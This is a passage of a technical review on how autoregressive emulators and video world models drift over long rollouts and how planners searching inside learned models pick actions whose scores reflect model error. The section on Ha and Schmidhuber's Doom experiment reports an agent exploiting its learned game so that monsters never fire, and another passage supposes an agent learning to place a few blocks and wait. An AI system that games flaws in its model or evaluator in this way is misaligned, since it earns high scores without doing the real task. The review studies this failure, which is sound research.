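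Researchers have to look at how a long rollout fails. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026) presents an ocean emulator that ran stably for 180 days. Its output didn't fade into a smooth average, the most damaging failure for climate work. But its eddies, the ocean's medium-sized swirls, had too little energy, and its large-scale anomalies in quantities the water carries were too strong. These results describe a single rollout and are not an estimate of the emulator's skill.

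A stable emulator can also diverge suddenly. In *Deep learning model emulators for marine biogeochemistry forecasting from days to decades* (2026), one emulator of ocean chemistry and plankton stayed close to its simulator throughout the test years, while another was stable until mid-2025 in the simulated record and then diverged rapidly. Within the first ten days of a forecast, long before any instability, an emulator in the same paper also blurred the sharp layer that holds most of the chlorophyll.

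An emulator's errors can also grow too slowly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models for the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance eventually changes the weather everywhere. The models spread errors from small scales to large ones correctly, but very small errors grew more slowly at first than they do in the real atmosphere. Bangera and Gupta found the same kind of fault in one emulator with an amplification ratio of 0.48, which damped its own errors more than the solver would have. Such a model looks stable, but running it from several slightly different starting points would give too narrow a range of outcomes.

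In *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting*, Yang and Xue (2026) present MeLISA, an emulator for turbulent flow that, much like a video generator, generates a block of frames at a time from a few earlier ones. They score short forecasts point by point, and longer rollouts by statistics such as how the flow's energy divides between large and small swirls and how quickly it mixes. Matching each frame separately doesn't ensure that the sequence changes at the right rate, so they add a penalty to the usual loss for errors in how much the flow changes between frames at several distances in time. MeLISA beat the standard neural emulators they compared it with on both kinds of score.

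### Conditions absent from the training data

The recursion treats the one-step error as constant, but that error will usually jump when a rollout or a user takes the model into unfamiliar conditions. Weather forecasts provide a natural test because some places break their weather records every year. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that AI models mostly outperformed the leading European physics-based model over all cases, but that the physics-based model did better on record-breaking events.

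Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that such results don't show that AI models can't extrapolate. The models in those comparisons gave a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If highs of 38 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, the best single forecast by that measure is 40 °C, which is two degrees too low whenever the high reaches 42 °C. Even an ideal forecast of the average will therefore underestimate extremes if it is tested only on days that turned out extreme.

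Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI systems that produce ensembles, or sets of possible forecasts, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. They defined a record as the most extreme value for each place and calendar month in 1979–2021 and scored the forecasts for 2022. Their main score counts both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI systems' errors were 18% to 34% lower for heat records and 34% to 41% lower for cold records. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest AI system did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about heat and adds that the AI models missed far fewer records.

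The AI advantage for heat was larger, at 55% to 62%, for temperatures far beyond the old records. But only 28 cases that extreme occurred, many of them perhaps in the same heatwave, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened. Much of the AI systems' lead came from avoiding false alarms. On the 28 real events, two of the four AI systems had larger errors than the physics-based ensemble when the researchers scored the full forecast. Rankings also changed with the dataset used as the truth. Against the European centre's own estimates of the current weather, three of the four AI systems had overall temperature errors 43% to 61% higher than the physics-based ensemble in two-day forecasts.

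Records are also only a mild test of extrapolation because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a temperature that is new for one place may be ordinary somewhere else, and a global model has trained on both. A different climate is a harder test. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) gave ocean emulators conditions from the Earth's distant past that were absent from their training data, and compared their response with the simulator's. For emulators trained on a simulation of the steady pre-industrial climate, the average correlation between the two responses fell late in training to 0.21 and 0.12 in the Pacific for two training runs, and to about zero in the Atlantic. The paper therefore reports results from earlier versions of the emulators instead of the ones with the lowest training loss.

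*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) reports that climate emulators have largely achieved stability but not reliability outside their training data. It proposes using the differences between seasons as a convenient stand-in for climate change. Video researchers could do something similar by testing on a natural category of data held out of training, such as all the hard pushes, instead of on a random sample.

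### What carries over to video, and what doesn't

The recursion applies to any model that runs on its own output, whether the state is a temperature map or a stack of compressed video frames. So does its main lesson, which is to measure amplification before paying for a larger model. A developer can estimate a video generator's amplification by starting it from two slightly different histories, with the same actions and random noise, and tracking how fast the two videos diverge. It is harder to tell how much of that divergence comes from the physics itself. Bangera and Gupta could use a solver for this, but a robotics team has no such solver for a real table, so it would have to repeat nearly identical pushes on the real robot or make the comparison in a simulator.

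In robot scenes, amplification is also less regular than in weather. A block sliding across a table isn't chaotic. If its predicted position is 1 cm off, it will still be about 1 cm off when the block stops, so the amplification is close to 1 and a more accurate model gets a proportionally longer horizon. But when the gripper brushes a tall cup, a millimetre's difference can determine whether the cup tips over. The error grows enormously within a fraction of a second, then stops growing because the cup has either fallen or not. For contacts like this, an average growth rate is nearly meaningless, and no model can remove the sensitivity.

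Several of the remedies have counterparts in video. Researchers already train video models with noisy histories and on their own rollouts. A generator that removes noise step by step also handles faint detail in the way PDE-Refiner does, although compression into latents may discard some of that detail first. CasEm suggests tracking a few quantities, such as each object's position, in a separate model that corrects the video. An engineer would still have to choose the quantities, and a block's position is harder to predict in isolation than a molecule's centre of mass because it depends on contacts and friction.

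Built-in integrators are the remedy least likely to transfer, because they rely on steps so short that little changes, while video generators predict a second or two at a time. *DiffusionRollout* (Yoo, Koo and colleagues, 2026) studies the resulting trade-off in emulators that predict several steps at once. Accepting the whole window means fewer calls to the network, and so fewer new errors, but the next window then starts from the least accurate frames. Accepting only the first frame gives the next window a more accurate start but requires more calls. The paper's method generates several versions of each window and keeps only the frames on which they agree closely. Disagreement between versions tracked the true error well on four equations. The choice of window matters for video too, since restarting more often in the lamp study made the swing die away faster. However, the equations tested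 allow only one correct future, whereas a video generator's samples may disagree without being wrong, because two tables that look alike on camera can have different friction.

This hidden information is the most fundamental difference between emulators and video models. Most emulators receive the complete state, so a better network can keep reducing the one-step error. Video models receive only what the camera shows, and adding parameters can't make up for what it misses.

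When a rollout drifts into an odd state, an emulator's developer can also run the solver from that state to calculate what should happen next, then add the result to the training data. When a video generator drifts into a scene that never existed, with a cup slightly the wrong shape or a block half inside the table, there is no recording of what should have happened next.

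## How long video models stay accurate in rollout

Developers of video generators have had to train them on imperfect histories without a solver to supply the correct continuation, and their methods have made rollouts much longer. In 2024, some interactive models lost the scene as soon as the player looked away. By August 2025, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could keep a scene largely consistent for several minutes. But these durations mostly measure how long a scene looks right. When researchers compare a robot world model with recordings of a real robot, the rollouts usually last seconds.

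### What the frames leave out

A video model has to infer the state of a scene from pictures. One frame shows where a block is, but it takes two to show how fast the block is moving and three to show whether it is slowing down. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this. World models from reinforcement learning often keep a running summary S and update it with each new frame O and action A:

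S(t) = Enc(S(t−1), O(t), A(t−1))

The summary can record things that are out of sight, and it stays the same size however long the rollout runs. Most large video generators don't have one, so they lose information about anything that has left their window of past frames. A longer window takes more memory and computing time.

Ctrl-World, a robot world model trained on the DROID recordings, takes six past frames as input. At five frames per second, they cover 1.2 seconds if they are consecutive. If the robot's arm then hid a block from one camera for two seconds, none of that camera's six frames would show the block when the arm moved away, and the model would have to predict where it was, or whether there was one, without them. Ctrl-World uses three cameras, so another view may still show the block.

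Early game models had poor memory. GameNGen, Google's generated version of Doom, lost track within seconds of where unseen enemies were and how much ammunition the player had, according to heise online's report on Genie 3. In Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft, looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground produced a completely new world, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2024). Genie 2 could retain some of what had gone out of view. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put Genie 3's visual memory at up to a minute, which is 1,440 frames at its 24 frames per second, and the model has to use that history several times a second as new inputs arrive.

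The model's own output also passes through the compression network repeatedly. Ctrl-World encodes each clip it generates and adds the result to its history, so any detail lost in one pass is missing from the next. If each pass removed 2% of the fine contrast, about a quarter of it would be gone after 14 passes. Models that keep the latents skip this step but still carry forward any errors in them.

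### Giving each frame its own noise level

Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues argue in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) that more data won't close the gap left by teacher forcing, because teacher forcing by design never trains a model on imperfect histories. This is a little too strong, because a larger model makes smaller mistakes and so produces more accurate histories.

Boyuan Chen and colleagues at MIT published one remedy in 2024, called Diffusion Forcing. In ordinary training, the software mixes a whole clip with noise at a single level t. Diffusion Forcing draws a separate level for every frame, so that frame i becomes

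x(i) = (1 − t(i))·z(i) + t(i)·n(i)

and the network learns to remove the noise from each frame using the others that came before it. Teacher forcing is the special case in which every past frame has a level of zero. Because the network has practised with noisy histories of every kind, the software can treat its own past output as slightly noisy during a rollout. The network then relies on it less and corrects small faults.

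How well the noise hides errors depends on how they are spread across the picture. At a noise level of 0.1, the noise is about 11% as strong as the picture, which is enough to hide a 5% error in a single latent number. But if the same 5% error affects 100 neighbouring numbers, the network can in effect average them, which cuts the noise to about 1% and makes the error easy to detect. A cup that has grown slightly too wide is this second kind of error. A higher noise level would hide it, but would also hide the exact position of everything else on the table.

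### Training on the model's own rollouts

Self Forcing (Huang et al., 2025) exposes a video model to its own mistakes during training. The model generates the first chunk of video from noise in a few steps, uses that chunk as the history for the second, and continues to the end of the clip. The loss then covers the whole clip. To save memory, gradients flow through only one denoising step per chunk.

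The loss can't simply compare the generated clip with a recording, because after a few chunks the two may show different events. If the generated cup has tipped over and the recorded one hasn't, the next recorded frame is the wrong target. In the main version of Self Forcing, a teacher model that generates whole clips at once gives the direction that would make the clip more like the teacher's own videos. Another network, trained on the output of the student (the model being trained), gives the direction towards what the student already produces. The correction is the difference between the two directions.

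This solves the missing-recording problem but has two drawbacks for planning. The loss is low when the student's clips are as varied and plausible as the teacher's, so the student can learn to stay stable without learning any physics that the teacher lacks. Losses of this type also tend to drop rare outcomes, so the student might show a pushed cup staying upright every time when it would really fall one time in ten.

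Later methods combine the two ideas. Rolling Forcing, also from 2025, removes noise from several frames at once, with more noise on the later ones, so the model can start on one frame before finishing the last. It also keeps the opening frames in memory as an anchor, which should help keep colours and lighting steady, though those frames show the table before the robot has moved anything. Runway's *Research Papers* page lists a September 2026 system, Solaris, that generates a computer interface frame by frame as the user moves the mouse. Solaris is trained on its own outputs and distilled into a few noise-removal steps to keep long sessions coherent in real time.

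### Reinforcement learning on a robot model

Robot models rarely have a larger teacher model to learn from. Bardhan and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train Ctrl-World on its own rollouts, and called the result PersistWorld. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The model starts from one true observation and generates between zero and nine clips on its own output. Short rollouts leave a nearly clean history, and long ones leave a badly damaged one.
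2. The software freezes that history and generates 16 different continuations from it.
3. It compares each continuation with what the real cameras recorded. The score R combines three measures of image similarity, averaged over the frames and the three cameras: R = −LPIPS + SSIM + PSNR/32. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, SSIM compares local structure, and PSNR depends on the average pixel error.
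4. It turns the scores into weights r between 0 and 1. A continuation one standard deviation or more above the group's average gets 1, an average one gets 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation or more below gets 0. The model then trains on the five best and the five worst.

The training loss has an unusual form. Let x₀ be a continuation, x_old the clean video that a slowly changing copy of the model predicts from a noisy version of it, and x_θ the prediction of the model in training. The loss is

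r·|x⁺ − x₀|² + (1 − r)·|x⁻ − x₀|²

where x⁺ = x_old + β(x_θ − x_old), x⁻ = x_old − β(x_θ − x_old), and β sets the strength of the update. Multiplying this out shows that, for a single continuation, the loss is lowest when

x_θ = x_old + ((2r − 1)/β)·(x₀ − x_old)

A weight of 1 therefore pulls the model towards the continuation, a weight of 0 pushes it away equally strongly, and a weight of 0.5 has no effect. The method doesn't backpropagate through the denoising steps, which would take a lot of computation. Even so, training took two days on eight NVIDIA H200 chips, mostly because generating the rollouts is slow.

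Bardhan and colleagues tested the model on unseen DROID recordings. They gave it one observation and the recorded gripper positions, then had it generate 14 clips in a row, which they say last about 11 seconds. (Fourteen five-frame clips would last 14 seconds at five frames per second, so neighbouring clips may share a frame.) PSNR rose from 23.0 with the original model to 24.4 with the trained one on the outside cameras, and from 17.8 to 19.4 on the wrist camera. This means the typical pixel error fell from about 7% of the brightness range to 6% on the outside cameras, and from about 13% to 11% on the wrist camera. The trained model beat the original on about 98% of the recordings, and people who saw both next to the real video preferred it in 174 of 217 comparisons. In the paper's illustrated example, a bowl turns into a blob within seconds in the original model's video but keeps its shape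 in the trained model's.

These gains are consistent but modest. Both models get worse as the rollout goes on, but the trained one does so more slowly in the plot of wrist-camera scores against time. The method also improved models adapted to two other robot datasets, raising PSNR from 23.8 to 26.6 on RT-1 and from 25.2 to 26.4 on Bridge.

Reinforcement learning may not account for most of the improvement. Bardhan and colleagues also trained a version on its own rollout histories to reproduce the recorded frames, an approach similar to Self Forcing. Over rollouts of ten clips, it scored 25.35 on the outside cameras, against 25.52 for the full method, and 20.17 against 20.40 on the wrist camera. They don't report the original model's scores on this test, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. But the two versions' scores are close enough to suggest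 that training on flawed histories matters more than the choice of loss.

Scoring object pixels and robot pixels separately helps keep a static background from inflating the result. PSNR rose by 1.35 on object pixels in both views, and by 1.6 to 1.7 on robot pixels. A plausible reason for the difference is that the action inputs specify where the gripper should be, so a model can learn to correct a drifting arm, but nothing in the input specifies where a misplaced cup should be.

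The score also ranks continuations only against each other, so if the cup ends up in the wrong place in all 16, the least bad one still gets a high weight. A picture of a cup 1.5 cm out of place can also score better than a blurred cup in exactly the right place. Bardhan and colleagues say that their rewards don't yet enforce physical or geometric constraints, but that the method could use rewards that do.

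The researchers also fine-tuned an existing policy on 50 rollouts from each world model and tested it on a block-picking task with a real robot. Average progress was 35% without fine-tuning, 56% with rollouts from the original world model and 67% with rollouts from the trained one. With only 20 attempts per policy, the difference between 56% and 67% could easily be chance. When they used the world models to evaluate three policies on three tasks, the correlation with real results barely changed, at 0.82 against 0.80, although mistakes in ranking the policies became less serious.

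### Genie 4 and GWM Worlds 2

The systems with the longest advertised rollouts let people explore scenes, most of which have no real counterpart for comparison. Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

Accounts of how long a Genie 4 session lasts differ. Google DeepMind's product page gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Google had announced a few minutes of interaction and one minute of visual memory for Genie 3, so Gangwar may be comparing memory, or the comparison may be with the public version of Genie 3. Either way, Genie 4's stated session is no longer than the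 one Google announced for Genie 3 fourteen months earlier. Genie 4 adds sound and lets users change more of the scene while it runs.

Other models help Genie 4 with hidden state. Gangwar describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated prompt into smaller steps, monitors the frames as Genie 4 generates them, and revises the steps if the user changes something. The written steps don't blur or drift as video does, so they work as a small, reliable memory for the plot of a scene, but they are too coarse to record where a block came to rest.

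Google's robotics experiment works in a similar way. Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the robot carrying them out. This might help generate varied training video. But planning requires predicting what a given motor command would cause, and the captions instead specify what should happen.

According to the product page, the drift that Google acknowledged at the launch becomes more noticeable after several complex edits or when the user moves around. Google also shortened the sequences in its demonstrations. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects several faults that viewers found even in those. A second castle appears as the camera moves, a square tower becomes round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although the prompt specified none. These examples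 come from online forum comments about selected clips, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Popular AI also notes that Google published no repeatable physics test with the launch.

Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a system that generates 720p video at 24 frames per second, with sound, while the user moves the camera and types instructions. Its sessions have "no preset length" because the scene continues from each new input, but Runway doesn't state how long the video stays accurate. A model could run for an hour while every object in the scene slowly turned into something else.

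### What the published lengths measure

Robot models tend to be measured better, but over shorter rollouts. *DriftWorld* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot model that generates frames in one pass, at over 40 frames per second. (The name refers to a training method, not to drifting video.) On its three real-robot datasets, the model predicts one frame at a time and feeds each frame back in. Its training loss treats the current frame as an example to move away from, which is relevant to long rollouts because it discourages the model from ignoring the action and predicting no change. But the image-quality scores cover only eight frames, which would be 1.6 seconds at Ctrl-World's frame rate.

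The table compares these systems with two from earlier sections, the 3D World Simulator and a version of the video generator Wan that Li and colleagues adapted to a swinging lamp.

| System | Length | What the length or test refers to |
|---|---|---|
| GWM Worlds 2 | No preset limit | How long a session can run |
| Genie 3 | A few minutes, with up to a minute of memory | Google's description of visual consistency |
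| Genie 4 | About one minute, or up to two | Google's session limit, or a press report of scene consistency |
| PersistWorld | About 11 seconds | Similarity to real video, plotted against time |
| DriftWorld | 8 frames | Similarity to recorded video |
| 3D World Simulator | 200 steps | Distance between predicted and real points |
| Wan, adapted to a lamp | 12 seconds | Position of the lamp in millimetres |

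The systems at the top of the table run longest and have the weakest evidence of accuracy. As with emulators, a rollout can be stable without being accurate, since a scene can look consistent for minutes while its objects end up in places they would never have reached in reality. PersistWorld's 11-second result is more informative because real cameras recorded the outcome of the same commands. But a PSNR of 24 doesn't translate into centimetres, so it can't establish whether a block is within 1.5 cm of where the model puts it, which matters when a planner is choosing between two pushes. The lamp study measured position, but only for one object that nothing touched. Its results also changed with window length, so a horizon measured at one setting may not hold at another.

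### An error curve that would settle the question

To measure how long a video model stays accurate, researchers would need to track real objects, for example with markers or extra cameras. They would have a robot carry out several hundred sequences of commands, each lasting a minute or more, then give the model the opening frames and the same commands. The commands should include pushes that no demonstrator would choose, because a planner will consider them. The researchers would then plot the error in each object's predicted position, in centimetres, against time.

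A single curve isn't enough to explain the error, so the same plot should include three others. The first would show the model's error when it receives true frames at the start of every window. The gap between this curve and the ordinary one would show how much error comes from the model relying on its own imperfect predictions. The second would show how much the outcome varies when the real robot repeats each sequence several times. The third would show the error from predicting that the scene stays frozen, because a model that can't beat that baseline is no use for planning.

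How error grows over time would matter as much as its size. Suppose a model misplaces a moving block by 1 mm in each second of video. If the errors all point the same way, the total reaches 1.5 cm after 15 seconds, but if they are independent, it typically takes 225 seconds. Contacts would cause sudden jumps in error, so a plot of error against time should separate sequences in which the gripper only slides things from those in which something could tip or slip. For the second group, the share of rollouts with the right outcome would be more useful than the average position error.

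A separate test should measure how well models track hidden objects. The arm or a screen would cover a block for 1, 5, 20 or 60 seconds, and researchers would measure the block's position when it reappears in the model's video. In half of the tests, something should push the block while it is hidden, and the commands should make the push clear. A model could pass when the block stays still by remembering earlier frames, but to pass when the block moves, it would also have to track the block's position while it is hidden.

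Researchers could then summarise each model by when the share of its rollouts still within 1.5 cm falls below 90%. With 100 sequences of each kind, the standard error of that percentage would be about 3 points. Repeating the test on several sizes of one model, all with the same training against drift, would show whether larger models stay accurate for longer or only produce video that looks right for longer.

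## What goes wrong when a planner searches inside a learned model

A planner adds a source of error to those already in the rollouts, because it selects which rollout to act on. An action can score highest because it is good or because the model overestimates how well it will turn out, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Why searching harder can make the choice worse

Suppose every candidate action has a true success rate of 0.5, and the model's predictions scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the action with the highest one. That prediction will be about 0.65 with 10 candidates, 0.75 with 100, and 0.82 with 1,000, but the chosen action will still succeed only half the time.

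The search in this example only creates false confidence, since all the actions are equally good. When one action is better than the rest, search can also make the planner choose a worse one. Suppose the centre push leaves the block 2 cm from the mark, the corner push leaves it 5 cm away, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The planner picks the wrong push about 2% of the time. If we add 98 more pushes that would also leave the block 5 cm away, the chance that at least one of the 99 bad pushes looks better than the good one rises to about 32%, even though the model is just as accurate.

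Search usually still helps when the candidates vary a lot in quality. Suppose the true success rates had a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.5, and the prediction errors also had a standard deviation of 0.1. Out of 100 actions, the one with the highest predicted success rate would have a predicted rate of about 0.85 and a true rate of about 0.68, compared with an average of 0.5 for an action chosen at random.

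The more serious problem is that a model's errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose 95 of 100 equally good actions are familiar from the training data, with typical errors of 0.05, and five are unfamiliar, with typical errors of 0.2. A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted score will choose one of the five almost four times in five. Search therefore favors actions that are missing from the training data. Model errors can also produce false successes when a team only tests a finished policy in the model, but in that case no search is selecting for those errors.

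### How a small one-step error becomes a large error in a plan's value

Errors also build up along a plan. Reinforcement learning researchers have a classical bound on this, the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for plans of a fixed length. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a plan's value is its total reward over H steps. Suppose also that at every step the model assigns a probability of δ to the wrong next states. After t steps, the chance that the model and the world have parted company is at most t·δ. If every reward after that point counts as lost, the error in the plan's value is at most

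δ·(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = δ·H(H − 1)/2

With δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 out of a possible 10 for a ten-step plan, and at most 12.25 out of a possible 50 for a fifty-step plan. Making the plan five times as long raises the limit on the error about 27 times.

This overcounts slightly, because t·δ eventually exceeds 1 and a probability can't. Lobel and Parr use the exact chance instead, which gives 0.44 and 10.5. These figures can't be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case where the error equals the bound: the world gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model has a probability δ per step of moving into a state with no reward. They also show that the model's best plan falls short of the truly best plan by at most twice the error in value, because the model's estimate may be too low for the truly best plan and too high for the one it ranks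 first. For the fifty-step plan, that is a loss of up to 21 out of 50.

When the model generates video, the bound is informative only if the states are outcomes that matter to the task, such as whether a cup is standing or has tipped over. If the states are exact positions, a model that always puts a block 1 mm from its true position gets the state wrong every time, so δ is 1 and the bound is useless. A value-equivalent model could also get many states wrong without making the plans worse.

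A harder condition to meet is that the error must stay below δ for every state and action, because training controls only the average error over recorded ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses this average instead, but adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. The penalty can be large for a planner that searches widely. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that sharper proofs can't shrink these bounds much, so any improvement has to come from training the model towards a different objective.

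In practice, planning success falls steeply as plans get longer. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, searched for plans inside DINO-WM on the Push-T task. The planner succeeded in 74% of trials when the goal was 25 steps away, 28% at 50 steps and 6% at 80. Model error isn't the only cause, since longer plans are also harder to find. A different planner, using the same model but with a correct video of the task to follow, succeeded in 98%, 72% and 36%. So much of the failure at 50 steps came from the search, but at 80 steps most trials failed even with the correct video.

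### The agent that cheated its learned game

A well-known case of a planner exploiting its model comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018). They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a network on them to predict what would happen next, including whether the player died. They then trained a small controller entirely inside that network.

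In Ha and Schmidhuber's early runs, the controller learned to move so that the monsters in the learned model never fired. Sometimes a fireball began to form, and the controller made it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes the episode.

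They tried to remedy this by making the learned game more random. A temperature setting controlled how widely the network sampled among possible next frames. The table shows the average score in the learned game and the average over 100 real games.

| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

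At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned model never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent therefore got a nearly perfect score in the model but did no better in the real game than a player moving at random (210). Adding randomness made any particular flaw in the model less dependable and so harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn from.

The table also shows why a developer can't use the model to choose its own settings. The temperature that scored best inside the learned model, 0.10, scored worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the right value only by playing the real game.

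### Starting short rollouts from real states

The standard remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a state that really occurred. Janner, Fu and colleagues called these branched rollouts in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). Their algorithm, MBPO, picks a state from its record of real experience, runs the model a few steps from there under the current policy, and trains the policy on many such fragments. By the bound above, five ten-step rollouts that each start from a real state have a total error of at most 2.25, compared with 12.25 for a single fifty-step rollout. That holds only if the new policy would really reach those starting states.

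MBPO learned to control a simulated four-legged robot in 300,000 steps of experience, while the leading method without a model needed 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the model's rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. The policy wasn't exploiting the model's errors, since its scores inside the model closely tracked its real scores and were, if anything, lower.

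The theoretical bound was best at a rollout length of zero, which, taken literally, meant not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how fast the model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error rose more slowly for models trained on more data, and with the measured rate in place of the worst case, the bound was best at short rollouts. This is some of the better evidence that more data helps a model generalise to new behaviour, but it comes from small simulated robots whose full state was available to the model.

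The practice has carried over to robot video models. *DexWAC* (2026), a system for dexterous manipulation, starts every imagined rollout from a real observation, keeps it short, and penalises a policy for moving far from the actions in its original training data. *WoVR+* likewise avoids generating long stretches of video before the part it trains on.

### Learning inside a video world model

Dreamer 4, part of the Dreamer series, applied this approach to a large video generator. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, then used it to train an agent that did not interact with the game until its final test. The hardest goal was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

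Hafner and colleagues made several choices that keep the agent from exploiting the model's mistakes. They started every imagined rollout from a moment in the recordings. They also kept a fixed copy of the policy that only imitates the players, and penalized the agent for straying from it. Half of each training batch showed players succeeding at a task, and the other half was not selected for success. They trained the policy's imitation on the first half but trained the video prediction only on the second, to avoid "optimistic generations", since a model that saw mostly successes would learn that attempts usually succeed.

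In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. A vision-language model trained to imitate the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven games (0.7%), but no earlier agent had found any by learning from recordings alone. Its gains over pure imitation were larger for harder items, as we would expect if the agent learns something from practice in the model that the recordings don't show.

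The accuracy of the world model probably mattered a great deal. In a separate test, a person completed 14 of 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but only five in the larger version of Oasis, the earlier Minecraft imitation. Oasis tended to finish structures by itself after the player had placed a few blocks, so an agent rewarded for building walls there could learn to place a few blocks and wait.

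Minecraft's rules are fixed and its physics is crude, so we can learn little about friction from these results. Researchers have since applied the method to robots, with extra protection against errors. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which improves a robot policy inside a video model and then retrains the model on what the improved policy did. The retraining is needed because a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. *HaWMPO* (2026) lowers the reward for stretches of a rollout in which the model has badly hallucinated.

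### Tests that close the loop

These systems use the model for training. In the closed-loop tests of *World-in-World*, an agent uses a video model to choose among several plans, carries out the one that seems best, and plans again from a new observation. The table compares the agent's result without a video model to its best result with one.

| Task | Agent alone | With the best video model |
|---|---|---|
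| Identifying a partly hidden object (success) | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Reaching the place shown in a photo (success) | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Manipulating objects with an arm (success) | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The first two tasks mainly require predicting what the camera would see from a different viewpoint, and the gains there are clear. The gain in manipulation is only four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. Video generators without further training on robot actions didn't help with manipulation. A weaker starting policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7%, but that only brought it level with the stronger agent working alone.

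More search helped with recognition, where success rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when the agent ran the video model 11 times per episode instead of three. The training data covers camera movement around buildings well, so the model's errors there are small and the agent is unlikely to choose a plan because of them.

Recent results on manipulation are better. *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a policy to propose up to 32 ways of doing a simulated two-armed task, generated a video of each, and used a vision-language model to pick the one that looked most successful. With 32 candidates, the success rate rose by 19.1 percentage points to 78.0% for the π0.5 policy and by 21.4 points to 62.4% for another policy. Because the candidates all came from a trained policy, the search could not stray far from actions that policy would take.

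Zheng and colleagues' experiments also show that a model can become too optimistic when its training data leaves out failures. When they removed about 200 hours of failed attempts, success with the second policy fell from 62.4% to 51.6%, although success with π0.5 fell by less than one percentage point. They also note that predictions can be accurate enough to show whether a single attempt succeeds, yet still lead to two similar attempts being ranked in the wrong order.

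Better-looking video wouldn't necessarily help a planner. *WorldArena* (2026) found that commercial generators such as Veo 3.1 led on visual quality but did little better than other models on robot-specific measures. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) points out that no benchmark yet compares, skill by skill and under the same conditions, a policy that plans with a world model and one that acts directly. That makes it hard to tell which robot skills benefit from search.

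### Deciding when to trust a plan

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a way to tell from the training data alone whether a planner's choice deserves trust. Their method, called CURE, rests on a bound on regret:

regret ≤ ε·‖α* − α‖ + E[û(best action) − û(planner's action)]

The score the model predicts is û. The first factor, ε, is the model's error in that score on the training data, after subtracting the average error across actions. The weight α of an action is how often the planner takes it divided by how often it appears in the data, and α* is the same ratio for a planner that always takes the truly best action. The double bars denote a root mean square over the training data. If a planner always takes the action with the highest predicted score, the last term is zero or negative, so its regret is at most the model's error times the planner's lack of support in the data.

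Suppose the corner push is best but the planner chooses the centre push. If a quarter of the recordings show corner pushes, the support factor is about 2.3. If only 0.5% do, it is about 14, and a developer would have to cut the model's error to about a sixth to make up the difference. If no recordings show a corner push, no finite cut would be enough.

Nobody knows the best action in advance, so Kim and colleagues compare the planner with each fixed action b in turn:

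certificate(b) = E[û(planner's action) − û(b)] − ε·‖α(b) − α‖

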